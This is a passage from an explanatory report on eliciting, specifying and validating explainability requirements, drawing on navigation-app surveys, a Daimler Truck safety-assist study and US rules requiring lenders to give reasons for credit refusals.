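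The survey also asked for three advantages and three disadvantages of explanations. The most common concern, raised in 48 of about 177 statements, was that explanations would contain unnecessary information. In another 35 statements, respondents described explanations as annoying, tiring or boring, and in 28 they expected explanations to get in the way, for example by cluttering the screen. In 24, they said that explanations could make the system harder to understand, perhaps because of technical language.

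The benefits people hoped for were often the opposite of the harms they feared. They disagreed about whether explanations would save or waste time. In nine statements, people expected explanations to put the user in control, while in 11 they expected them to take control away. Some of these conflicts depend on the design. For example, an explanation that appears unasked and can't be switched off takes control away from the user, even if the same text would be welcome on request.

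Only 17 of the 231 statements about advantages mentioned trust, although clients and researchers often expect explanations to produce it. The most common hope, expressed in 47 statements, was to understand the system better.

The participants were mostly confident with technology, and Chazette and Schneider don't claim that the sample represents either country. Werz, Borowski and Isenhardt (2024) held focus groups with 26 lay users for *Explainability as a Means for Transparency?* and found that people's demands for transparency depend on how much an error would matter. The percentages from a navigation survey are therefore a poor guide to what loan applicants want.

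### How explanations affect other qualities

Chazette, Brunotte and Speith used the same 229 papers to build a catalogue of 57 qualities that explainability can affect, from usability to development costs. The catalogue records whether explainability affects each quality positively, negatively or, in many cases, either way.

| Quality | How an explanation can help | How it can harm |
|---|---|---|
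| Usability | People find what they want more easily | Too much information overwhelms them |
| Correct decisions | People know more about the option on offer | People agree with a wrong suggestion |
| Safety | Developers can meet safety standards more easily | The explanation distracts someone at a critical moment |
| Privacy | People discover which inputs reveal sensitive facts, so developers can remove them | The explanation itself discloses sensitive facts |
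| Security | People learn how the protections really work and adapt to them | Attackers learn how to get around the system |
| Maintenance | Developers understand the system's logic | Developers have one more component to maintain |

Explanations can only harm trade secrets. NUNAV, for instance, spreads drivers over several roads to prevent congestion. If the app told a driver that it had sent her down a side street because too many others were heading for the main road, she would understand the detour, but a competitor would learn something about the method. If many drivers reacted by taking the main road, the explanation would also undermine the routing.

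The catalogue doesn't include estimates of how large these effects are. The researchers backed each one with an example from the literature, which they searched up to March 2020. They also held a workshop with seven software engineers, who agreed with every effect from the literature that they hadn't thought of themselves. Their agreement is fairly weak confirmation, because people readily accept a plausible effect once they are shown it. The catalogue is more useful as a checklist. A team that goes through it will at least notice that a spoken explanation could distract a driver, and can test for that.

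### From an objective to a measurement

Chazette, Brunotte and Speith describe how a team can get from a general aim to a test, using a reference model with three phases: requirements analysis, design and evaluation. Their example is a hypothetical manufacturer of fully self-driving cars that wants passengers to understand the choice of route.

In the first phase, the manufacturer sets two objectives. It wants passengers to understand the route because forthcoming rules will require it to inform them, and it wants to improve their experience for commercial reasons. The team then identifies the constraints. Passengers have time to compare routes before the journey but little time during it, so an explanation of a route change has to arrive early and be quick to understand. The team also chooses a type of explanation, in this case causal, which gives the cause of an event, such as a traffic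 jam that delays the car.

In the design phase, the team decides how to produce and present these explanations. The hypothetical car chooses routes with a neural network, so developers have to add a separate module that uses a method such as LIME to extract the reasons. The car then presents them in a casual tone through speech, icons, animations and perhaps short texts.

For the evaluation, Chazette, Brunotte and Speith suggest measuring how long passengers take to act after they receive an explanation. They also suggest comparing passengers' mental models of what the system does with the engineers' account of it. A user study can cover the passengers' experience. The first two measures are best used together, because a passenger who acts quickly may have understood the explanation or simply obeyed it.

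The example does not include a criterion for accepting or rejecting the car. The manufacturer would have to set a pass mark, such as nine in ten passengers being able to name the cause of a route change before the exit. The example also starts from the client's needs. One objective serves the regulator, the other serves the business, and neither comes from passengers. A real project could correct this by asking passengers what they need before it fixes the objectives.

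Chazette, Klös and colleagues (2022), in *Requirements on Explanations*, added explanations to an existing navigation system. Their team included Florian Herzog of Graphmasters. They first drew on the literature to build a quality framework covering the outside factors on which an explanation depends, the characteristics it should have, and methods for evaluating it. They used the framework to design the explanations, then tested them in an experiment. The explanations led people to use the system more often, accept it more and be more satisfied with it.

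These results matter to a company that wants to keep its customers, and they show that a team can get from an analysis of needs to a test in an industrial setting. But they don't establish that drivers understood their routes any better, since drivers might be just as satisfied with a false reason for a detour. Chazette, Brunotte and Speith distinguish two levels of evaluation. System-level evaluation measures how explanations affect another quality, such as satisfaction. Explanation-level evaluation assesses the explanations themselves, for example whether people understand them. A requirement for explainability needs an explanation-level test, whatever the system-level results.

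### Questions that nobody prompted

App reviews show what puzzles users when no researcher has asked. Obaidi, Deters and colleagues collected 2,366 reviews of four NUNAV apps from the two main app stores. They looked for explicit needs for explanation, where a user asks a question, and implicit ones, where one expresses confusion or surprise. One user, for example, wanted to know why the app sometimes vibrated.

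A filter based on words and phrases flagged 540 reviews as certainly or possibly expressing a need for explanation. Two requirements engineers checked these by hand, along with reviews the filter had not flagged, and found 158 such needs in 148 reviews, so at least 392 of the flagged reviews were false alarms. Confusion is hard to detect from keywords because many people write "how" or "why" without wanting an explanation.

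The next problem was finding someone who could answer. Four members of the Graphmasters support team assigned the needs to categories and to teams within the company. The question about vibration, for instance, went to the mobile team as a case of unexpected system behaviour. The researchers used these assignments to link each category to the teams most likely to know the answer, which identified a correct team in 79.2 per cent of cases. A script also searched for an existing support article. If it found none, staff looked through earlier replies in the app store, and wrote a new reply only if those didn't help.

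The categories came from a taxonomy, a classification of the kinds of things people want explained. Droste, Deters and colleagues (2024), in *Explanations in Everyday Software Systems*, built it from 315 needs that people had described in a survey. Its main categories are:

- system behaviour, such as why the app did something unexpected
- interaction, or how to reach a goal with the software
- privacy and security
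- domain knowledge, such as the meaning of a technical term
- the user interface, such as why a button has moved

Sorting users' needs this way helps because different categories require different work. A question about a moved button requires a note from the designers, and SHAP would not help. A question about a strange route may require information about how the routing system chose it. In everyday software, system behaviour and interaction were the most common categories, so many of the explanations people want have little to do with how an algorithm reaches its output.

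Few reviews express a need for explanation: about 6 per cent of NUNAV's did. *Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (Unterbusch et al., 2023) found about 5 per cent across a range of apps, including 8 of 221 reviews of the navigation app Waze. In Chazette and Schneider's survey, by contrast, 72 per cent of answers expressed a clear interest in an explanation. Neither the reviews nor the survey shows what share of users need one. Most puzzled drivers never write a review, and people who do are often annoyed about something. The survey has a different problem, in the question itself.

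### Why people say yes

People may answer a question about an imagined situation differently from how they would act in a real one, which researchers call hypothetical bias. Respondents to the navigation survey were reading a questionnaire about explanations, rather than sitting in traffic with an appointment to keep. A sudden change of route seems more interesting in that setting than it might on the way to work.

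Users tend to accept any explanation they are offered. Researchers call this the "why-not" mentality, and it adds to the bias. A team that takes these answers at face value will build too many explanations, and users will face clutter and interruptions they didn't consider when they said yes.

The research method may affect how often people appear to want explanations. In an earlier study that Chazette and Schneider describe, Bunt and colleagues used interviews and a diary to examine people's everyday use of services such as YouTube, Amazon and Facebook, and found that they rarely wanted explanations. Part of the difference may come from the services, since a strange video recommendation matters less than a strange route. But people who record their needs as they arise are also less likely to imagine needs they don't have.

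Chazette and Schneider's survey suggests an easy way to reduce the why-not effect. When asked for disadvantages, 85 of the 107 participants answered, so drawbacks are evidently not hard to think of once someone asks. An interviewer could therefore ask users what drawbacks a proposed explanation would have for them before asking whether they want it, or could offer a choice between an explanation and a less crowded screen. This wouldn't remove hypothetical bias, because the choice would still be imaginary.

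Deters and colleagues tried to avoid questions by detecting the need for an explanation from biometric measurements of the user. These measurements didn't predict the need reliably, and Obaidi and colleagues still described such signals as unreliable in 2026. Even if a navigation app could reliably detect that the driver needs an explanation, it would still have to work out whether the route, the traffic or an unfamiliar symbol was the reason.

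### Interviews, focus groups and surveys

Teams will have to keep asking people, so how they ask matters. In *How to Elicit Explainability Requirements?*, Obaidi, Klünder and colleagues (2025) compared three methods at a large German IT consulting company where employees used a web-based program for personnel management. The researchers ran two focus groups of six people each, 18 interviews and an online survey with 188 valid responses.

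They also varied when participants saw Droste and colleagues' taxonomy. One focus group and nine interviewees saw it from the start. The others first described their needs freely, then saw the taxonomy and could add more. The survey also used this second procedure, and the table gives the procedure's results for all three methods. The hours include participants' time and, for the focus group and interviews, the moderator's time.

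| | Focus group | Interviews | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 6 | 9 | 188 |
| Distinct needs from free questioning | 19 | 96 | 327 |
| Distinct needs after the taxonomy | 27 | 133 | 364 |
| Distinct needs per participant | 4.5 | 14.8 | 1.9 |
| Distinct needs per hour of people's time | 4.5 | 11.5 | 9.3 |
| Share of needs that were repeats | 4% | 10% | 23% |

Interviews were clearly the most productive per participant. They also did best per hour, although the survey came close. Interviews with only free questioning were the most efficient variant, producing 12.7 distinct needs per hour. Focus groups did worst, perhaps because six people have to share the talking time that one interviewee would have alone.

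The survey found the most needs in total but also the most repeats, with one need coming up 17 times. Obaidi, Klünder and colleagues treat repetition mainly as redundancy. But knowing that 17 people have the same question is useful when deciding what to build first, and nine interviews can't provide that information.

The methods also turned up different needs. Of the 133 needs from the interviews, 105 appeared in neither the survey nor the focus group. The researchers recommend combining interviews with a survey, and this small overlap is the best argument for doing so, because a team that uses only one method should expect to miss many needs.

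Nine interviewees came up with 96 distinct needs through free questioning, and their total rose to 133 after they were shown the taxonomy. Some of that gain might have come from asking a second time. But the nine interviewees who saw the taxonomy from the start produced only 105 distinct needs, even though both groups spent about 20 minutes on average. Obaidi, Klünder and colleagues suspect that showing categories too early narrows people's thinking. With only nine people in each group, the difference could also be due to who happened to be in each.

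The taxonomy is particularly helpful for finding needs that people don't think of by themselves, which may be the most important ones in a high-risk system. None of the nine interviewees mentioned privacy or security during free questioning, but three such needs came up after they had seen the categories. These numbers are tiny, but organisations using language models similarly told Balayn and colleagues that they couldn't ask about harms they didn't know of.

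These counts have several limitations. Of the 895 people who started the survey, only 277 finished it. The researchers then removed responses they considered irrelevant, including "I have no needs". That is reasonable for collecting as many needs as possible, but it excludes people who didn't want explanations, so the results can't show how common the wish for explanations is. Counting distinct needs also gives a trivial question the same weight as a serious one. Some of the needs were for missing features, which better explanations wouldn't supply.

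The hours in the table don't include sorting the answers and turning them into requirements. Obaidi and others tried to automate that work in *Automatic generation of explainability requirements and software explanations from user reviews* (2025), using 58 reviews of the Spotify mobile app. An industrial automation manufacturer helped them create the dataset, which paired each review with a manually written requirement and explanation. The AI's requirements were often less relevant and less correct than those written by people. Evaluators frequently preferred the AI's explanations for their clarity and style, but these also contained errors. A company that chose the explanations users liked best could therefore end up with some that are well written but false.

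Researchers have studied how to elicit explainability requirements much more than how to document them. *Elicitation and Documentation of Explainability Requirements* (2025), a literature review, found 13 studies on elicitation and only two on documentation.

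## A truck safety system: writing the requirement down

A team that knows what people want explained still has to write it down in a form that developers can build to, and few researchers have studied how teams do this. In *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability*, Habiba, Mauser and colleagues (2026) watched eight practitioners at Daimler Truck take explainability requirements through elicitation, specification and validation. The researchers know of no earlier study that covers all these steps in a real company.

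The requirements concerned Active Side Guard Assist, which warns truck drivers of cyclists and pedestrians beside the truck and can brake automatically. Misunderstanding this system is more dangerous than misunderstanding a navigation app, because the driver may run someone over.

### The system and the rules for it

A truck with a trailer often drives straight on into a junction before it turns, so that the trailer clears the corner. A cyclist alongside may think the truck isn't turning, and the driver may not be able to see the cyclist. According to Daimler Truck's *Available now* (2021), the company has sold an assistant that warns of people in this position since 2016 and added automatic braking in 2021. If the driver doesn't respond to the warning tones, the system can stop a truck that is turning at up to 20 km/h. It uses the angle of the steering wheel to detect when braking is needed.

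According to Daimler Truck's *Active and Passive Safety*, the current version combines radar and camera data and monitors both sides of the truck. The company describes the sensors there, but not which parts of the detection it trained from data. In the North American version, Heavy Duty Trucking reports, a yellow triangle lights up in the pillar beside the windscreen when the radar detects a moving object on the passenger side. The triangle turns red if the driver signals or begins a right turn. The triangle is already a very short explanation, since it shows the driver where the danger is, though not what it is.

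The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) requires trucks and buses to have systems that detect pedestrians and cyclists close to the front or nearside and either warn the driver or avoid the collision. UN Regulation No. 151 contains the technical details for cyclists, and the Australian Government's *Australian Design Rule 105/00* (2023) reprints it in full. The UN regulation distinguishes a mild information signal, which comes on early whenever a bicycle is in a critical position, from a stronger warning for when a collision becomes likely. The two are separate because drivers tend to ignore strong warnings that come too often.

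Most of the regulation is a good model of how to write requirements. In one test, a dummy cyclist passes a stationary truck at 20 km/h, and the information signal must come on before the bicycle is within 7.77 metres of the front of the truck. That is the distance the bicycle covers in 1.4 seconds, the driver reaction time assumed in the regulation (20 km/h is about 5.55 metres per second, and 5.55 × 1.4 = 7.77). In another test, the signal must stay off while the truck passes a traffic sign, so a manufacturer can't pass by leaving it on permanently.

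The regulation specifies to the centimetre when a signal has to appear, but it is much less exact about whether drivers understand it. The regulation requires that it be "easily understandable for the driver" that the warning refers to a possible collision. To check this, a tester activates the warning in a stationary truck and verifies that it complies. The regulation sets no minimum share of drivers who have to understand the warning.

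### How the study worked

The eight participants were three development engineers, two product engineers, a safety engineer and two researchers. Habiba and colleagues asked them to think aloud as they worked, so that the recordings would show where they got stuck.

For elicitation, the participants split into three groups. One used interviews, one used brainstorming, and one used task analysis, which breaks a user's job into steps and asks what each step requires. The researchers and participants then merged the results into one document. New groups specified the requirements, each with a different technique. The participants then validated the finished requirements, again using three techniques. The whole group discussed the difficulties after each step.

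### Eliciting without a shared idea of an explanation

The participants had no common understanding of what an explanation is. Their ideas depended on their background and role, so the requirements they produced were vague, abstract or conflicting. The developers whom Umm-e-Habiba and colleagues interviewed also disagreed about what explainability means, but they came from 11 companies. The Daimler Truck participants worked for the same company and were discussing the same system.

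Each technique also had its own problems. In the brainstorming group, a few people dominated and the conversation drifted towards familiar qualities such as performance and safety, which are easier to measure. The group using task analysis struggled to find the points in the driver's work where an explanation belonged. This is hard for a system that acts within seconds, because drivers most want to know what is happening at the worst time to read anything.

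### Three ways to specify a requirement

**Structured natural language** uses ordinary sentences in a fixed pattern, such as "When [event], the [system] shall [action] within [time]." The pattern makes a missing event or time limit easy to spot. Participants found that it encouraged detail, but they didn't know how to make explainability measurable. Their requirements often overlapped with those for transparency, fairness and accountability, and some were much more abstract than others.

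**Use-case diagrams** show who uses a system and for what. A stick figure might represent the driver, with a line to an oval labelled "turn right". This works well for separate functions, but explainability affects many functions at once. The driver may need one explanation when the assist gives a warning, another when it brakes, and a third when dirt covers a sensor. A single oval labelled "explain" would hide these differences. The participants left some things out and oversimplified others, and their diagrams lacked acceptance criteria.

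**Softgoal interdependency graphs** are designed for qualities that conflict. *Engineering Cooperative JADE Agents with the AMCIS Methodology* (2013) defines a softgoal as a goal with no clear-cut criterion for deciding whether it has been met. "Drivers understand why the truck brakes" is a softgoal, unlike "the truck stops within five metres", which has a clear criterion. Analysts break each softgoal into smaller ones until they reach functions that someone can build, then link these functions to the softgoals. *Integrating goals after prioritization and evaluation* (2014) marks each link ++, +, 0 or −, according to how far the function supports the softgoal.

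For the truck, a spoken message such as "cyclist on the right" might get a ++ for understanding but a − for keeping the driver's attention on the road. A symbol might get a + for understanding and a 0 for attention. The team can then see what it gives up with either choice. The graphs come from a framework by Chung and others, summarised in *A Framework for Managing Quality Requirements for Machine Learning-Based Software Systems* (Habibullah, Gay and Horkoff, 2024). Analysts using Chung's framework also record the reasons for each decision, which is useful if someone later asks why the truck shows a symbol instead of speaking.

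The graphs helped participants reason about trade-offs, but they were complex and hard to manage, and people had to think about the whole system before they understood it well. A graph also can't replace an acceptance criterion. A softgoal by definition doesn't have one, so somebody still has to decide how many drivers must understand the braking and how to test their understanding.

### From vague needs to empty validation

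To validate the requirements, some participants held walkthroughs, reading through a document together to look for problems. Others gave structured user feedback or checked legal compliance. Many of the requirements were too vague to evaluate. Discussions often turned to whether the wording was clear, when they should have been about whether the explanations would help anyone understand or decide.

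Compliance checking was the only technique in which the law came up. The participants had trouble interpreting the legal terms, and no legal expert was present. They also saw a conflict between the transparency the law requires and the company's wish to keep technical details confidential.

Habiba and colleagues conclude that the problems accumulated from step to step. Suppose, for example, that an interview produces the need "drivers should understand interventions". One engineer takes this to mean the warning triangle and another thinks of a record for accident investigators, but neither notices the difference. The next group rewrites the need as "The assist shall provide transparent explanations of its interventions." At validation, nobody can say whether the triangle satisfies this, because the requirement doesn't specify who should understand what. So they discuss whether "transparent"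 is the right word. A better validation technique wouldn't help them much, since the information they need was lost in the interview.

The study's design probably made this worse. The groups passed a document forward from one step to the next, while a team in an ordinary project could go back and ask drivers what they meant. The study also didn't have the same people specify something like a braking distance with the same techniques, so it is unclear how much of the difficulty is specific to explainability.

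The evidence is thin in other ways. It comes from eight participants at one company, and only two or three used each technique, so it can't show which technique is best. None of them was a truck driver or fleet operator, so even the "user feedback" came from engineers and researchers. Only one had seven or more years' experience with requirements, and none had that much with AI. The paper doesn't include any of the requirements the participants wrote, so readers can't judge how bad those requirements were.

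These results also come from the first phase only. Habiba and colleagues plan to develop a framework for explainability requirements, evaluate it with the same practitioners, and then extend the work to other organisations. The practitioners are likely to find the framework useful because their own difficulties shaped it, so the tests at other organisations will be more informative.

### A guideline for the wording

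Obaidi and colleagues' guideline addresses one part of this problem, how to word a need that the team has already identified. To develop it, they screened 70 papers, kept eight, and interviewed three software developers, which gave them 24 candidate properties of a good explainability requirement. They dropped three that were hard to separate from the others, as simplicity is from understandability, or that had little to do with wording.

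In an online survey, 20 practitioners rated the remaining 21 properties from 1 to 7 for usefulness. People tend to rate qualities like "clarity" highly, and almost every property scored well. The researchers had therefore also asked each person to pick the five most and five least important properties, and they relied mainly on the top-five choices. They checked the resulting shortlist against ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, an international standard for requirements, and settled on ten properties.

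The table applies these ten to a requirement a truck maker might write: "The assist shall explain its interventions." The verdicts are illustrative.

| Property | What the writer should do | Does the sentence comply? |
|---|---|---|
| Unambiguity | Allow only one interpretation | No. It could cover warnings, braking or both |
| Clarity | Make the intent obvious at once | Partly. It is short, but its purpose is unclear |
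| Understandability | Use plain language that all readers can follow | Yes |
| Verifiability | Give measurable criteria | No |
| Readability | Use short sentences and simple words | Yes |
| Structuredness | Follow a template | Partly. It has a subject and an action, but no trigger |
| Singularity | Cover exactly one thing | On the face of it |
| Objectivity | Avoid judgements such as "good" | Yes |
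| Terminological clarity | Define the terms | No. "Explain" and "interventions" could mean many things |
| Completeness | State who acts, when, how and with what result | No |

The sentence is useless to a developer but meets about half of the properties. The drafting tool based on the guideline scores a requirement from 1 to 4 on each property and combines the scores into a total out of 100, so a readable but empty requirement could get a respectable total. A team that uses the guideline would do better to require verifiability and completeness and treat readability as a bonus.

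The ten properties don't include correctness because nobody can judge it from the wording alone. For a similar reason, Obaidi and colleagues left out audience orientation, which means fitting the requirement to the people it is for. Both omissions are sensible in a guideline about wording. But the Daimler Truck participants disagreed about the hardest questions, which were what explanations should achieve and for whom, so the guideline would have helped them only after they had settled these.

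### Did the guideline and its tool help?

Obaidi and colleagues tested the tool with six people who work with requirements. Each wrote three requirements by hand and then three with the tool, starting from needs that users had expressed in app reviews. The average time per requirement fell by 23.5 per cent, from 1 minute 51 seconds to 1 minute 25 seconds.

The researchers acknowledge that some of the saving may come from practice, since all six worked by hand first. Even if the tool accounts for all 26 seconds, that is a small part of the time a team spends on a requirement. The interviews about personnel software described earlier took about 20 minutes each, before anyone had written a requirement.

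Next, 18 software developers compared the requirements in pairs, without any context from a real project. On a scale from −3 to +3, the median rating for how much a requirement would help them implement it was 2 for requirements written with the tool and 1.5 for those written without it. The median for how well the requirements were formulated was 1 for both. Neither difference in ratings was statistically significant. Asked which version they would rather implement, the developers chose the one written with the tool 124 times and the one written without it 107 times, with 93 ties.

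The participants had the guideline both when they used the tool and when they wrote by hand, so the study can't show whether the guideline itself leads to better requirements. A third group with neither the guideline nor the tool would have answered that question, which is arguably more important for companies that already have a language model and only need to know what to ask of it.

Two of the tool's requirements did especially badly. One was ER 11, the vague request for explanations in a mathematics app described earlier.

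The other, ER 17, had the lowest median rating for formulation, 0.5. It required a shopping list to show the right amounts of juice, with the app's iPhone version as a suggested model for later work because that version seemed more advanced. The wrong quantities were a bug, and explaining them would not have helped the user, who needed a correct list. The tool treated the complaint as a need for explanation and reworded it.

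The tool ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small language model now well out of date. A current model would probably have identified ER 17 as a description of a bug, but it couldn't have determined which part of the mathematics app confused the user behind ER 11 unless the review included that information. Obaidi and colleagues make the same point about vague input and recommend that a requirements engineer inspect it before anyone starts drafting.

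### Templates

A template can at least make missing information visible. In *Documentation of Non-Functional Requirements for Systems with Machine Learning Components*, Bajraktari, Krause and Kücherer describe one they developed at the German IT company adesso, where employees had no consistent format. It has fields for the goal, its acceptance criteria, the quality concerned, the part of the system it applies to (such as the training data or the model), its priority and the person responsible.

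The example starts with a vague goal, that the training data must be of high quality, and makes it precise with three acceptance criteria. The team must have removed all duplicates, the two classes in the data may differ in size by at most 15 per cent, and someone must have checked at least a tenth of the data by hand and found 95 per cent of the labels correct. The template helps less with explainability, because it leaves the choice of measures to the team.

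The first draft also included the role of the person who wants the requirement. The researchers removed it after two of the five expert reviewers said it added no value. That may be right for training data, which have to be free of duplicates whoever is asking, but it takes the most important piece of information out of an explainability requirement.

Habibullah and colleagues propose a longer template that adds fields for how to measure the quality, what target to reach, which other requirements conflict with it and who or what suggested it. Three of the five practitioners they interviewed wanted the framework to give more weight to stakeholders' roles, contrary to adesso's advice. Three also said that filling in the template for every requirement would be difficult and take too long.

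A numerical target can still be unrealistic. Habibullah and colleagues give the example of a model that must detect lane markings with an F-score of 99.99999 per cent. The F-score combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of real markings that the model finds. To confirm such a score, a team would need tens of millions of test cases, with labels more accurate than people usually produce, so in practice no one could verify the requirement.

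### One vague requirement rewritten for three groups

The requirement "The assist shall explain its interventions" concerns at least three groups: the driver as end user, the fleet operator as client, and the authority that approves the truck for sale. The rewritten version below is an illustration, with invented figures and trials. Here, "intervention" means automatic braking, not warnings.

| | Driver | Fleet operator | Approval authority |
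|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The assist starts to brake | The assist has stopped a truck | The manufacturer applies for approval |
| Content | Whether it detected a cyclist, a pedestrian or an unidentified object, and on which side | Time, speed, what the assist detected and where, and whether the driver responded to the warning | The conditions under which the assist warns, brakes or switches itself off |
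| Form | A symbol on the mirror display for that side | A one-page report in the fleet software | A written description with worked cases |
| Time limit | Within 0.5 seconds | Within 24 hours | Together with the application |
| Acceptance criterion | In a simulator, 54 of 60 professional drivers can name the object and the side within 3 seconds of stopping | 18 of 20 fleet managers can identify the cause of braking in at least four of five test reports | An outside engineer who has only the description correctly predicts what the assist does in 57 of 60 test-track situations |

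In structured natural language, the driver's requirement is: "When the assist starts to brake, it shall show a symbol for the detected object on the mirror display for the side where the object is, within 0.5 seconds." The driver needs this information because he may want to pull away as soon as the truck has stopped, and someone may still be beside it. The mirror display is a realistic choice because Daimler Truck already uses it for the assist's visual warnings.

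If exactly 54 of the 60 drivers succeed, the system passes, but the success rate among all drivers could plausibly be as low as 80 per cent. A manufacturer that wants to be confident that the rate is at least 90 per cent has to test more drivers or set a higher pass mark.

The manufacturer would have to build a separate log to supply data for the fleet operator's report. New trucks in the EU have an event data recorder, but its only purpose under the EU's regulation is to record collisions, so it may not record a stop that prevents one. Its data are anonymised, and national authorities may receive them only for accident research and analysis. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/2220* (2024) also rules out retrieving them over a wireless connection.

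This log could bring the client into conflict with the end user. The operator knows who was driving each truck, so it could use a report that shows whether the driver responded to a warning to discipline him. Drivers might reasonably want that line removed, while the operator might reply that it needs the line to tell whether its drivers need training. Rewording the requirement can't resolve this conflict, but writing a separate requirement for each group at least reveals it before anyone builds the log.

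The requirement for the approval authority can build on UN Regulation No. 151, which requires the manufacturer to explain the system's sensing and warning strategy in enough detail to help the authority choose the worst conditions for testing. The rewritten version extends this to braking, which the regulation doesn't require, and replaces "enough detail" with a test of prediction. This test suits a system with learned parts because its developers can't list every situation in which it would overlook a cyclist, but wrong predictions show where their description is incomplete. The authority should choose the 60 situations, since a manufacturer could pick easy ones.

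### Checking the result

The rewritten requirements meet the guideline's ten properties much better. Each has a trigger, a result and a measurable criterion, and defining "intervention" removes the main ambiguity. They are still short enough to read easily.

The fleet operator's requirement is not singular, because it covers both recording the data in the truck and presenting them in an office. It should become two requirements. Different teams will probably build the two parts, and the drivers object more to what the truck records than to how the report looks.

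A six-word sentence has become four requirements, with trials involving 60 drivers, 20 fleet managers and an outside engineer. The practitioners who complained to Habibullah and colleagues about the effort had reason to. This much work is reasonable for a function that can stop a heavy truck in traffic, but not for every dashboard icon.

All four requirements could still be wrong, because nobody asked drivers what they wanted explained. Automatic braking may puzzle drivers less than the assist staying silent when a cyclist is right beside them. The cause could be a dirty sensor. UN Regulation No. 151 requires an optical signal for that case, but drivers may not know what the signal means. Even a well-worded requirement about braking would not help them understand it.

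The acceptance criterion for drivers also has a gap, because it doesn't specify what the assist should detect in the simulator. If every run involves a cyclist on the right, a display that always shows a cyclist on the right will pass. On the road, a truck with this display might brake for a traffic sign, and the driver would believe he had nearly hit a cyclist. To test whether the explanation is faithful, the trial has to include pedestrians, objects on both sides and false detections. Checking the criterion against the guideline's ten properties would not have revealed this gap, because the criterion is measurable and has only one interpretation.

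The symbol may also draw the driver's eyes to the display when he should be looking out of the window. A softgoal graph would have shown this possibility, and the trial could measure where drivers look.

Finally, if false detections cause most of the stops that puzzle drivers, the manufacturer should reduce them before adding explanations. One of the three types of requirement in Obaidi and colleagues' guideline is a change to the system that makes an explanation unnecessary. For example, the manufacturer could require that the assist brake for a stationary object in no more than one of every 10,000 turns.

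## Refused credit in the United States: a fixed duty to give reasons

In the truck example, the manufacturer had to work out for itself what each group needed explained. In the United States, Congress settled part of that question for lenders in 1976, when it amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) to require them to give reasons when they refuse someone credit. The duty is decades older than the machine-learning models many lenders now use, and it applies unchanged to decisions made with those models.

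### What the applicant gets

Under *§ 1002.9 Notifications* in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers, a lender has 30 days from receiving a completed application to tell the applicant in writing that it has refused. The letter must either give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. If the applicant asks within 60 days, the lender must provide the reasons within 30 days of the request.

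A lender that refuses credit must give specific reasons, and they must be the principal ones. It can't just write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet its internal standards. Even if true, neither statement explains what in the applicant's own case led to the refusal.

Lenders don't have to give a fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help, according to the CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*. Each reason must be a factor the lender actually scored or considered. The lender can't leave out a principal reason because it looks odd. For example, if the age of the applicant's car counted heavily, the lender has to list it.

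The CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* contains sample letters, one with a checklist of 23 common reasons and a space for others. It also shows how exact the wording has to be. A lender that considers only bank references should write "insufficient bank references", because "insufficient credit references" could lead the applicant to collect references that the lender ignores.

Regulation B specifies most of what "the system shall be explainable" leaves open: the audience, what must be explained, the deadline and the form. It doesn't require anyone to test whether applicants understand the letter. The lender also doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. Most people can guess that the lender wanted a longer residence. "Type of occupation", which appears in one of the sample letters, is harder to interpret, and by Bohlender and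 Köhl's definition it may not explain the refusal to a typical applicant.

The duty has several purposes, which the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) traces to a Senate report and court rulings. Lenders who know they must explain a refusal are less likely to discriminate. Applicants learn how to improve their credit and can correct any wrong information the lender relied on.

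Short reasons work well for correcting mistakes, since someone who has never missed a payment but is refused credit for "payment history" knows to look for an error. They are less useful for improving one's credit, because the applicant doesn't learn how much has to change. They help least with spotting discrimination, because the applicant can't see how the lender treated other people.

### The circulars on complex models

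The CFPB's 2022 circular stated that lenders have the same duty to give reasons even if their models are so complex that they can't easily tell why an applicant was refused. A lender can't defend itself by saying it doesn't understand its own model, and it may not use a complex algorithm if that prevents it from giving accurate reasons. In an endnote, the CFPB added that methods for explaining a model after the fact only approximate it. Lenders have to validate these approximations, which may be impossible for some models.

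The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) states that a lender can't just tick the closest reason on the checklist if the true reason is missing. Some models use data that applicants would not expect to matter, so the true reason may not be on the list. If a model rejects an applicant because of their profession, the lender would probably break the law by giving the reason as "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where they shop, "purchasing history" is probably too vague, and the lender would likely have to give details such as the type of shop or the goods bought.

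The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 and lists them in its *Withdrawn Guidance*. In the Federal Register (2025), it explained that it was withdrawing these and many other documents because it wanted to issue guidance only when necessary and when doing so reduced the burden on companies, because it was cutting back its enforcement, and because it saw no need to protect anyone who had relied on guidance that was never binding. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final".

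The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, counts 67 withdrawn documents in its summary of the CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), and writes that the bureau didn't question the conclusions of any of them in the notice. This is slightly overstated, because the bureau wrote that its guidance had in many instances been inconsistent with the statutes, but it didn't give either circular as an example.

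Lenders must still give reasons after the withdrawal, because that duty comes from ECOA and Regulation B. The circulars themselves imposed no legal requirements, and the rule against ticking the closest reason comes from the notes on the sample letters in Appendix C. Lenders no longer have the bureau's guidance on how the old rules apply to new models, including the example about professions. A lender could now argue more easily that "insufficient income" is close enough, but it would still have to explain how that reason is accurate when the model never scored income.

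In April 2026 the CFPB removed the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be illegal because of its discriminatory effect even if nobody intended to discriminate. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying and restricted credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. The bureau summarises these changes in *12 CFR Part 1002*. The effective date was 21 July 2026, according to *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

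In May the bureau reduced the data that lenders must report about small-business loans. Lenders will not have to report their reasons for refusals, so the bureau will not collect them for comparison. A refused business can still get the reasons from the lender, and none of the changes in the bureau's summary affects the letter to the applicant.

### How a scorecard produces reasons

Many lenders use a scorecard, which awards points for each factor and has a pass mark. To find the reasons for a refusal, the lender calculates how far the applicant's points for each factor fall below a baseline and ranks the shortfalls. It then prints standard phrases, called reason codes, for the largest ones. The ranking depends on which baseline the lender uses.

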